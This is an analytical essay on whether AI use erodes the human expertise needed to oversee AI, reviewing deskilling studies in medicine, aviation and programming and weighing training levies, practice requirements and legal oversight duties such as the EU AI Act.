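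*One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low, found that Khan Academy, an online learning service, produced similarly small gains in 18 Tennessee middle schools with or without an AI tutor, which pupils seldom used. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, by Liu and colleagues, compared sections of the same courses at an American university and found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile.

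None of these trials tested employing fewer teachers, the change that would save a government the most money. In Sierra Leone, where pupils gained most, teachers led the lessons, so the result is better evidence for giving teachers AI than for replacing them with it. The university result shows that students given a cheap new tool can learn less. A finance minister who cut school staff because AI tutors were cheap would be relying on an effect that nobody has yet measured, and any harm to pupils' skills would appear years after the savings.

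## Whether enough people would remain able to oversee AI

Any loss of skill would be most serious among the people who check what AI does. Most of them learned by doing the work themselves, often in the kinds of junior jobs firms are now cutting. The number of people able to oversee AI could therefore shrink even if schools stayed open and training budgets did not fall.

### What overseers have to be able to do

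Suppose a hospital lets an AI system set patients' drug doses, with pharmacists overseeing it. The pharmacists have to judge whether a proposed dose suits the patient, and to notice a dangerous one even after thousands of correct ones. If the system fails, they have to take over and work out the doses themselves. They also need the authority to switch it off and some confidence that nobody will punish them for a false alarm.

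People can have one of these abilities without the others. A hospital director can switch off an AI system but may not recognise a wrong dose. A junior pharmacist who recognises one may not dare to overrule a system that is nearly always right.

Skill gives people some of that confidence. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Those operators apparently trusted themselves to run the plant, and someone who had only watched it run would be less likely to switch it to manual.

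### How automation removes the practice

Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote about factories and aircraft, but much of the argument applies to AI. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to and leave people with the rest, including noticing that the machine has gone wrong and taking over from it. These are the hardest parts of the job, and people used to learn them by doing the easier parts.

Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while beginners overshoot, correct and overshoot again. This skill fades without practice, so after years of watching a screen, experienced operators may handle the process like beginners. They also have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the situation calls for more skill than usual.

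Understanding fades too, because people forget what they don't use. Bainbridge doubted that operators would remember much theory, or even understand it, if they learned it in a classroom without practical exercises. Operators who run a plant by hand also know its current state. Some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, which nobody can do when a failure leaves them only seconds to respond.

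People do not maintain these skills by watching the machine, and they are bad at watching it. Even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time depended on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience. Companies that use AI to write software are in a similar position, because their senior engineers learned to program without it.

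Operators who run a plant by hand become skilled through their work, while an automated plant has to pay separately for its operators to practise. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or training them on simulators. If ten operators each practised for four hours a week, 45 weeks a year, at €50 an hour, the practice would cost the firm €90,000 a year and add nothing to its output.

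Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends teaching operators general ways of solving problems instead of fixed responses. The more reliable the machine is, the fewer real faults people get to learn from. Bainbridge therefore concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Firms, however, are likely to see a rarely used skill as the easiest one to stop paying for.

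### Whether experts lose skills they already have

Airline pilots are the classic case, because autopilots do most of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 experienced pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The finding is relevant because overseeing AI depends mostly on this kind of thinking, though 16 pilots are too few to show how common the problem is.

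The most direct evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced AI with those from the three months after, both done without AI.

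The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it. At that rate, they would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000. The margin of error for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and a different mix of patients or the time of year could explain some of it. The review found no other direct evidence of this kind of deskilling.

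Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no such loss in Norway (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2026). Thirteen doctors at three clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
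|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the only significant change was that the less experienced doctors improved while they had AI. Six of the 13 doctors found fewer polyps at the end than at the start, five found more, and two hardly changed.

The Norwegian trial cannot rule out a loss like the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from about 28% to about 23%. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention, which would make them unlikely to lose skill from using it. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed no more than 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, which makes their results hard to interpret.

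Timing may explain the difference between the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once doctors work without AI again. That would reassure a hospital that wanted to give up AI, but it would not help a doctor who used AI every day and suddenly had to take over from it.

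Pedersen and colleagues also cite a study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. But the study lasted three years, and doctors may improve over that time anyway, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

### Whether beginners acquire the skills at all

Never learning a skill could do more lasting damage to people's capacity to oversee AI than losing it, because people can often recover a lost skill with practice but need full training to acquire one they never had.

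*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a Python add-on for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports a slightly larger gap, with averages of 50% with AI and 67% without it. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap was widest on debugging, or finding out why code fails, which people need to be able to do to catch AI's mistakes. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them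 on their own, which probably taught them more.

People used the assistant in very different ways, which the averages don't show. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use.

| How people used the AI assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from AI, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
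| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then had AI write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. The 12 in the last three rows averaged about 33%. This suggests that AI does little harm to people who keep trying to understand the work. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of using AI, so those who asked questions may have been more able or more interested to begin with.

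The experiment lasted about an hour and used a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents, which do the work without needing the user to think up questions. More than half the participants had programmed for at least seven years, so the experiment is better evidence about how experienced programmers learn a new tool than about how beginners learn to program.

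Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found a similar effect in a randomised trial at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The trial covered four 90-minute maths sessions and involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than pupils without it, but then scored 17% worse on a test. A third group had a version that gave hints without revealing the answer. They solved 127% more practice problems than pupils without ChatGPT and did as well on the test.

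Knowledge at Wharton reports that the pupils who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned. For oversight, this may be as serious as the lower scores, because people who wrongly believe they can check an answer will approve it instead of asking someone else. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) write in the abstract of *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* that learning still matters partly because AI is fallible and users have to check its output.

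Newer work suggests the same. FutureEd describes *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper, as part of a growing body of evidence that students let AI do the thinking they would have learned from.

These experiments measure what people can do after an hour or a few lessons with AI, so they do not show what happens over a career. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that AI companies' usage data cover huge numbers of people but do not record whether anyone is learning, while controlled studies measure learning in only a few people. It does not claim that AI is already eroding skills on a large scale.

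### Why firms and learners may invest too little

A firm that pays people to practise skills it rarely needs bears the whole cost, but others get some of the benefits. Suppose the €90,000 of practice lowers the yearly chance of a serious accident at the plant by 2 percentage points, and an accident would cost the firm €3 million and its neighbours €7 million. The practice would save the firm an average of €60,000 a year, so the firm does not pay for it, even though it would save the firm and its neighbours together €200,000.

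Poaching makes this worse, and overseers' discoveries also help other firms. If one bank's engineer finds a fault in an AI model, every other bank that uses the model can benefit without having paid for the engineer's training.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model of why learners may also underinvest. Good decisions require both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. The Stone Center, the MIT research centre that published the paper, gives the example of an investor in its summary, *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026). The investor has to understand shares and government bonds in general, but also know how much risk they can personally bear.

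People usually learn both kinds of knowledge at the same time. Someone who researches their own investments also adds a little to what everyone knows, perhaps by explaining something to a friend or correcting a common mistake. In the model, this contribution is a by-product that learners ignore when deciding how much effort to make.

In an invented example, an hour of study costs a learner €15 in time and is worth €20 to them. It is also worth 5 cents to each of 1,000 other people, or €50 in all. The learner studies because €20 is more than €15. Then AI offers personal advice nearly as good as what the learner would have worked out, so the hour is worth only €5 to them. They stop studying, although the hour would still have been worth €55 to everyone together.

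When many people stop learning, the shared stock of general knowledge shrinks, even though each person's decision makes little difference. General knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation are more useful together, so people then gain less from learning and study even less. In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, if AI's advice is accurate enough and people readily cut their effort in response, general knowledge eventually disappears, which they call "knowledge collapse". More accurate AI makes people in the model better off up to a point, then worse off because they stop learning.

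According to the Stone Center summary, the model implies a temporary ban on agentic AI to rebuild shared knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on how accurate AI's advice may be. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that better ways of pooling what people learn always make people better off, which is not true of more accurate AI advice.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) calls the proposed limits politically infeasible and prefers better pooling of knowledge that people have checked. It also points out that nobody has measured how much people cut back on learning when good advice is available, although the collapse depends on it. Shen and Tamkin's recordings suggest that the amount varies a great deal, since half the people they sorted kept trying to understand the code.

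Another objection is that the model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge, which looks weak now that AI does a growing share of research. If AI adds to shared knowledge, people's decisions could stay good even if they learned less themselves. But this does not solve the problem of oversight, because people must learn that knowledge before they can use it to check the AI that produced it.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations. Everyone in it belongs to a group that makes a single choice about how much to learn, with no older people to pass on what they know. Robbins argues that adding them would change the model's results on when knowledge is stable. Older experts do stay in a workforce for decades, which slows the loss of skill but also makes the loss harder to see.

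### How long a shortage would take to appear

Suppose people work in an occupation for 40 years, the same number enter every year, and then entry falls by half and stays there. Each year, a full-sized group retires and a half-sized one replaces it. After *t* years, up to 40, the size of the workforce relative to its original level is

1 − *t*/80

The number of people with at least ten years' experience does not change at all in the first decade, because everyone in that group started before the cut. From then until year 40, it is

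1 − (*t* − 10)/60

| Years since entry halved | Whole workforce | Under ten years' experience | Ten or more years' experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 75% | 100% |
| 10 | 87.5% | 50% | 100% |
| 20 | 75% | 50% | 83% |
| 30 | 62.5% | 50% | 67% |
| 40 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An employer looking for experienced overseers would therefore notice no change for ten years. Even after 20 years, five-sixths of them would remain, and a firm might manage by paying a little more or asking people to retire later.

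Recovery would take even longer. If entry returned to normal in year 20, the number of experienced people would keep falling for another decade, to 67%, because the small groups that entered in years 10 to 20 would still be gaining experience. It would stay at 67% until year 40 and recover fully only in year 60. An occupation could recover faster by taking in more beginners than it used to, but it would have fewer experts to teach them.

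Halving entry is a severe assumption. If entry fell by 19%, the size of the employment gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young Americans, the number of experienced people would be only about 6% lower after 20 years. Demand for experts could easily fall by more than that, in which case there would be no shortage.

The calculation also counts people instead of skills. Someone who starts in year 1 and relies on AI throughout counts as experienced in year 11, although they may have little practice working without it. If the Polish result is typical, existing experts could also become worse at unassisted work within months. Oversight capacity could then fall while the number of experienced staff stayed the same.

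### How much human oversight AI will need

People still direct much of the work at the companies that develop AI. Google's October report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research and development as a whole, and said that people remain involved although AI has automated parts of the work. According to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), AI completed 91.3% of code changes at Google DeepMind in September, but only 11.9% of the requests to merge new code were fully autonomous, meaning that they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the rest, people still had to set the direction, correct the work or rewrite parts of it.

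This shows how much the company relies on people now, but not how much expertise they need. Some of the instructions may have been simple, and a person can give three without understanding the code in depth. The share could also change quickly. In November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent progress. Both accounts can be true, because AI can speed up parts of the work while people still direct it.

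Human developers also review AI-written code across the wider company, where AI's share of new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026), in *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, describe one such review. Gemini 4 Argon worked unattended for 11 hours to make a program of about 205,000 lines run faster. Google's engineers accepted two of its optimisations, which cut one preparation step in long sessions by about 40%, and rejected four. Although the program had nearly 17,000 automated tests, the engineers still decided which changes to keep.

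AI might need much less human checking in future, because a small group of experts could inspect a random sample of its output instead of all of it. If 1% of a system's decisions are recognisably wrong, a reviewer who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If only one decision in 10,000 is wrong, the chance is 3%, and the reviewer would have to check about 30,000 to reach 95%. A few overseers can therefore find common faults but will usually miss rare ones, which can be the most harmful.

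The number of overseers needed also depends on how much AI produces. If a team of reviewers stays the same size while output grows tenfold, each item gets a tenth of the attention. This could happen at the firm that planned to cut its hiring of reviewers by more than 90%. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data do not show whether oversight of AI research can keep pace as the research speeds up. They propose measures that companies could track, including the share of their research spending that goes to capital.

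Machines can do part of the checking. A mathematical proof in a formal language is the clearest case, because a program such as Lean can check every step, however long the proof is. Someone relying on the result needs to check only that the statement is the one they wanted to prove, which takes far less skill than following the proof. Engineers can use the same method for some software, if they can state exactly what the software should do.

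Most work cannot be checked by proof. No program can prove that a legal strategy is wise or that a research project is worth the money. Another AI system can give an opinion, and may often be better than a person at finding errors, but someone has to know when to trust it. Bainbridge saw the same difficulty in control rooms, where an operator who relies on an alarm may not notice when it has stopped working. Machine checking reduces the number of people needed to inspect individual results, but some people still need to understand what the checks cover.

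AI may also help to train those people. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later, independent work of doctors who had trained with and without AI. The AI-trained doctors did better on measures of quality. The study covered only six doctors and used existing records, so other differences between them could explain the result. The Turkish pupils who received hints instead of answers did no worse than those who practised alone, and the trials of AI tutors had mixed results. AI can evidently teach in some forms, but beginners still need a reason to use it in the slower way when the faster way gets the work done.

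One reply, which Bainbridge also made, is that skilled people often oversee machines poorly anyway. If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge also cites a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

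If this is right, losing human skill would do less harm than it seems, because people provided less safety than they appeared to. Training more overseers would also be the wrong remedy for some systems. When a process can fail within seconds, Bainbridge recommends an automatic response, and says that nobody should build the process if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. But many of the AI failures that people worry about, such as a flaw in a widely used program or a mistaken medical guideline, would take weeks or years to do their damage. People have time to find these, and whether they succeed depends largely on how well they know the work.

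## Whether rules and subsidies can replace the lost incentive

A government that wants more training than firms will pay for can share the cost, help trainees pay, or make training or human oversight compulsory. Under the training rule, a firm trains a worker when the extra output it keeps, plus the value of the trainee's work, exceeds the cost. The table applies some possible measures to the earlier invented example, in which training costs €20,000 and the worker stays for five years.

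| Measure | What it changes in the rule | Result for the firm if AI does part of the trainee's work | Result for the firm if AI does the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −2,500 | −20,000 |
| Grant of €4,000 to the firm | Cost | +1,500 | −16,000 |
| Free course worth €6,000 | Cost | +3,500 | −14,000 |
| Worker accepts €800 a year less after training | Wage gain | +1,500 | −20,000 |
| Fine of €5,000 for not training | Cost of refusing | −2,500, so the firm trains | −20,000, so the firm pays the fine |

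Under partial substitution, any of these modest measures would be enough. Under full substitution, the trainee's work and the finished skill are worth almost nothing to the firm (zero in the table). The government would then have to cover the whole €20,000, and could just as well train people in a school.

### Levies and training funds

Governments use training levies to counter poaching, so that firms that do not train help pay for those that do. A firm owes the levy whether or not it trains, so the levy affects its decision to train only through the money it can get back by training.

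Since 2017, British employers with a yearly pay bill above £3 million have paid a levy of 0.5% on the amount above that threshold. In England they can spend this money only on fees for approved apprenticeship training, and they lose whatever they don't use in time. A firm with unspent money therefore gets the course free, but it still pays the apprentice's wage and pays for the time colleagues spend teaching.

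The levy did not bring in more beginners. Huband-Thompson and Lillywhite report that starts by people aged 16 to 24 have fallen by over a third since 2017, and the training rule suggests one reason. Suppose a firm puts an existing employee on the same €6,000 course, loses €2,000 of working time and keeps €5,000 of extra output. It loses €3,000 without the levy money and gains €3,000 with it. The levy money also makes a beginner profitable in the table's partial case. But if AI cuts the value of the beginner's work from €10,000 to €5,000, the firm loses €1,500 on the beginner even with a free course, while the existing employee is as profitable as before. So as AI gets better at junior work, more of the subsidy goes to people who already have jobs.

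The fall, most of which happened before generative AI, has other possible causes besides the levy. In 2017 the government also introduced new funding rules for smaller employers and required apprentices to spend a fifth of their working time in training, which made short, cheap programmes harder to run. The pandemic followed. Young people also told Huband-Thompson and Lillywhite that schools gave apprenticeships less attention than university, and many could not find one near home. All large employers had to start paying the levy at once, so there is no comparison group to show how much of the fall it caused.

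England's newest scheme for AI skills has also gone mostly to existing staff. In December 2025 the government approved an apprenticeship for AI and automation practitioners, at a level equivalent to the first year of a degree. By April 2026 it had 500 starts, 86% of them by people who had been with their employer for more than a year, according to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *Apprentices* (2026). About 70 people were newer to their firm, and some of them may have had long careers elsewhere. Training existing staff may be a sensible way to produce overseers quickly, because people who already know the work can judge how AI does it, but it does little to increase the number of people who will know the work in twenty years.

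The government has begun to direct the money itself. Since January 2026 it has paid for master's-level apprenticeships only for people who start them aged 16 to 21, with few exceptions. Crawford-Lee and Bourne (2026), in *Government's unpicking apprenticeship deal with employers*, object that the levy completed a bargain in which employers would pay and also decide how the money was spent. They run a training company and a council for universities that offer vocational courses, so they have an interest in the old system. But under that system employers spent the money where it earned them most, as the training rule predicts. Reserving money for young people changes that, though some employers may leave it unspent.

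Two German city-states have chosen a fund that pays firms for training apprentices. IG Metall's *Industry is cutting back on the next generation* (2026) notes that Bremen's law took effect in 2025. Firms there help to pay for the apprentices that others train. The fund rewards firms that train many apprentices and runs support programmes for firms and young people. bildungsklick's *Bremen* reports that the fund's board unanimously approved the first of these programmes in August 2026, with about €4 million to spend.

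Berlin threatened to introduce a levy if an alliance for apprenticeships failed to create 2,000 extra places. According to IG Metall, the alliance was still about 1,300 contracts short in early March 2026. Berlin's parliament passed the levy law on 26 March, and the city's law gazette, the Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt für Berlin (2026), published it on 15 April. The law's stated purpose is to create additional places permanently and fill more of the existing ones.

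Berlin's chamber of commerce and industry (IHK) replied in *Verordnete Ausbildungsquoten sind keine Lösung* (2026) that 40% of firms already cannot fill all their apprenticeship places. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, complained that firms must pay even if they cannot offer places. But ntv's *Mehr junge Menschen suchen Ausbildungsplatz* (2026) reports that in July Berlin had almost twice as many people looking for an apprenticeship as unfilled places, which weakens the chamber's objection. Firms and applicants are evidently failing to find or suit each other. A payment per apprentice does little about that, and Bremen's internships and workshops may do more.

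Nobody yet knows how many extra apprentices either fund has produced. The number matters because much of the money goes to firms that would have trained anyway. Suppose firms in a city would train 100 apprentices without help, and a payment of €2,500 per apprentice raises the number to 110. The fund pays out €275,000 for ten extra apprentices, or €27,500 each, which is more than it costs to train them. The payments still have some value because they move money from firms that do not train to firms that do, but they add little new training. In a paper that Work Shift describes, the researcher Lipson counts more apprenticeships among the safest policies but warns that subsidies may go to training that firms would have done anyway. She adds that training alone cannot make up for a fall in entry-level hiring.

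Unions can sometimes get firms to keep training without a legal levy. When the owner of an automotive plant planned to close it, the first warning sign was the end of the apprenticeship programme, and IG Metall negotiated to keep its 20 places a year. At a Siemens Energy site in Berlin, union pressure raised the intake from eight to around 80, although many of the new places went to students combining a degree with work. These are the union's own examples, from companies where it is strong. Young people in small software or marketing firms, where AI can do more of the junior work, seldom have anyone to bargain for them.

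A levy on wages also shrinks as AI replaces staff. An English firm with a pay bill of £20 million owes £85,000 a year. If AI lets it halve the pay bill, it owes £35,000, nearly 60% less. The firms that automate most would contribute least to training the workers who remain. A levy on revenue or profit would avoid this.

### Contracts, loans and grants

A trainee could also pay for training afterwards. In Kellogg Insight, Rayo suggests that firms could require apprentices to work for lower pay for an extended period after training. This lowers the wage gain in the rule and keeps the worker at the firm longer. A repayment clause has a similar effect, because a worker who leaves early owes part of the training cost. The sushi chef in Rayo's earlier example would not need to hold back knowledge if a court would enforce such a promise.

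The law often prevents firms from binding beginners in return for training. Germany's Vocational Training Act voids any agreement that makes apprentices pay for their training or restricts where they work afterwards, apart from a commitment made in the last six months of the apprenticeship. Legislators had good reason to be wary, since a firm that has bound its trainees has less reason to teach them well. Huband-Thompson and Lillywhite studied over 300 young English apprentices, including 100 who had dropped out. Many had weak or absent line managers, and some called their training a "box-ticking" exercise. Under a repayment clause, some of those who left would have owed money for training they never properly received.

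The same apprentices show how little beginners can pay toward their training. Some took weekend jobs, struggled to afford meals, or borrowed from family and lenders, and money worries led some to drop out. In the most deprived areas, 62.0% of apprentices complete their programme, compared with 65.4% overall. Cutting pay further to make training profitable for firms would probably make more apprentices drop out.

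Public grants and loans, which Rayo also mentions, would ease this, but their effect depends on who receives them. Money paid to the firm lowers its cost directly, while money paid to the apprentice changes the firm's decision only if the apprentice can then accept lower pay, which minimum wages limit. Grants to apprentices may still be worthwhile because more apprentices would finish.

A loan with fixed repayments leaves the trainee with the risk that AI will make the skill worthless. Someone who borrows €5,000 and repays €1,000 a year still owes €2,000 if AI takes over the work after three years. If repayments depended on income, as they do for English student loans, the state would carry that risk. A state that lends to people in many trades can usually cover the losses from one trade, but not from most of them at once.

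When AI can do only part of the work, contracts and loans can help trainees who have future earnings to offer but no way to pledge them. When AI can do all of it, training brings no extra earnings from which to repay a loan. Between these cases, the model by Garicano and Rayo implies that better contracts add little, because the firm has less knowledge left to sell.

### Rules that keep people in practice

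The law already requires people in some professions to keep practising their skills. In Europe and the United States, airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days before they carry passengers, though those made in a simulator can count. American radiologists who read mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, must read at least 960 every two years. England's breast screening programme expects 5,000 a year.

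Such a rule takes away a firm's right to operate if it neglects training, whereas a subsidy makes training more profitable. Because every competitor bears the same cost and can pass it on to customers, paying for practice does not put a firm at a disadvantage. At the automated plant in the earlier example, a rule would make the owner pay for practice they would otherwise skip.

There is little evidence that these rules preserve skill, partly because regulators apply them to everyone at once, which leaves no comparison group. The rules may also protect the wrong skills. The Boeing 747 pilots in the simulator study had more trouble with judgement than with flying by hand, and requiring a set number of landings does little to maintain judgement. Since 2019, American regulators have also required airlines to give pilots simulator practice in events such as stalls and unreliable airspeed readings,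 which exercises some of that judgement.

Rules that set a required number of cases have another weakness once doctors use AI. A radiologist could meet the requirement of 960 mammograms with AI marking the suspicious spots on every one. A regulator could require doctors to handle some cases without AI, but the Polish colonoscopy study suggests this may not be enough. Its doctors were already working without AI on some patients and still found fewer growths than before. Doctors working without AI could also miss things in real patients that it would have caught, so practice on stored images with known answers would be safer, at least for radiologists.

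Schools and universities could require practice earlier, before people enter a profession. Brookings' *Repaying the inheritance* compares AI with the calculator, which saves a student seconds of arithmetic, while a language model saves them writing a whole essay. It recommends carefully sequencing students' use of AI rather than banning it, with a higher bar for unrestricted use than schools set for calculators. The experiment with Turkish pupils supports the idea that the form of access matters. But universities can control how students work much better in an exam hall than at home, so in practice the rule would mostly govern assessment.

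When AI does only part of the work, requiring people to practice keeps their skills available for when it fails. Once AI can do all the work, firms have to pay for that practice permanently, with no ordinary work to help cover the cost, and firms in countries without the rule could undercut them. Aviation avoids much of this problem because states have agreed on common minimum standards for pilots, but law, programming and medicine have no equally uniform standards.

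### Duties to oversee AI

Governments can also create demand for skill by requiring human oversight of AI. The EU AI Act does this for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design them so that people can understand their limits, notice anomalies, guard against trusting them too much, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires the organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

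Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as machinery that already fall under safety law.

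The amendment also weakened Article 4, which since February 2025 had required developers and users of AI to do their best to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* explains, they must promote adequate knowledge but need not ensure a specific level. An employer might now comply by offering a course, whatever the staff learn from it. Article 26 has a stricter requirement for competence, but only for people who oversee high-risk systems. Most commercial programming and contract drafting, where AI is taking over much of the junior work, fall outside that category.

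Even where Article 26 applies, the Act does not define competence by an examination, a qualification or hours of practice, so employers will decide for themselves what counts, at least until standards or courts define it further. Suppose an expert costs €90,000 a year and someone who merely signs off the results costs €30,000. If the fine for inadequate oversight were €3 million, hiring the expert would save the firm money only if the signer raised its yearly chance of being fined by more than 2 percentage points. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of Article 26, which could be enough to make hiring the expert worthwhile, but only if inspectors can tell an expert from a signer.

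Documents show a named person and a signature whether or not that person can catch errors. An inspector can test this skill by planting errors. Airport security software already inserts false images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners watch and records how many they catch. A hospital could do the same with wrong drug doses in a test copy of its system. The method measures skill directly, gives overseers practice, and breaks the monotony that Bainbridge warned about, but it tests only for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

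The United States has no comparable federal law, but three bills before Congress or in draft would create a regulator for the most advanced AI models. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge the strongest to be the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are released or used internally. A federal centre for AI standards could also require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to forbid fully automated AI research. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes the bill as a minimum standard that leaves states free to adopt stronger protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

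Government evaluators would have less reason than a company's own staff to approve whatever they are given. The competing bills would have independent organisations do the testing, and lenient ones may get more business if AI companies choose and pay them. But the SAFE AI Act does not specify where government evaluators would learn to do this work. Few people outside the AI companies have worked on the most advanced models, so the government would probably recruit from the companies or compete with them for the same experts.

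Whether a requirement leads to any training depends on its timing. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given leading AI developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Nobody can train an auditor in four weeks, so the deadline can only shift existing experts between jobs. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, writes that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits too, which would increase demand for the same people. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would start after 18 months, a long time in AI but not long enough to train many experts from scratch. A requirement that everyone expected to last ten years would give universities and firms a reason to train people for it. The EU's delay gives them 16 more months to prepare for most high-risk systems, but they have less reason to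 start because the date has already moved once.

If AI replaces only part of the work, a law requiring human oversight adds to existing demand for the skill, and overseers can come from ordinary jobs. If AI replaced all of it, no ordinary job would teach the work, and the law would be the only reason to learn it. The law would then have to provide funding for long training as well as for the hours of checking, and specify how many overseers each system needs.

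### Whether such measures would last

Drago and Laine's argument applies to all of these measures because each depends on a government that still wants skilled people. A state that no longer needed educated workers could let a levy lapse or accept a signature as proof of oversight. The measures would then fail once AI could fully replace workers, even if they had worked well until then.

The reply is that governments should set up these institutions while they still see a use for them, because abolishing an institution is harder than never creating it. Norway's experience with oil gives this some support. So does the English levy, which has survived since 2017 under governments of both main parties, although its purpose has shifted. Crawford-Lee and Bourne's complaint is an example of how this works, because people whose organisations depend on the system defend it.

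Recent events also show the limits of such measures. The EU postponed its oversight duties before they took effect. No trained overseer's job depended on them yet, and few people had a stake in the original date. In its paper for the autumn 2026 election, Berlin's chamber of commerce was already calling the new levy a mistake (IHK, 2026). Employers and governments were still complaining of skill shortages when both happened.

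Governments may be more likely to keep investing in training for AI oversight than in general training, because those that depend on AI need to know when the system is failing or the company behind it is misleading them. This need would remain even if citizens were not productive, though it might justify training only thousands of people, not millions. Paying for this training would still be a problem if the money came from a tax on wages. The public fund of company shares that Drago and Laine propose would grow as the automated companies did, and could also pay for training.
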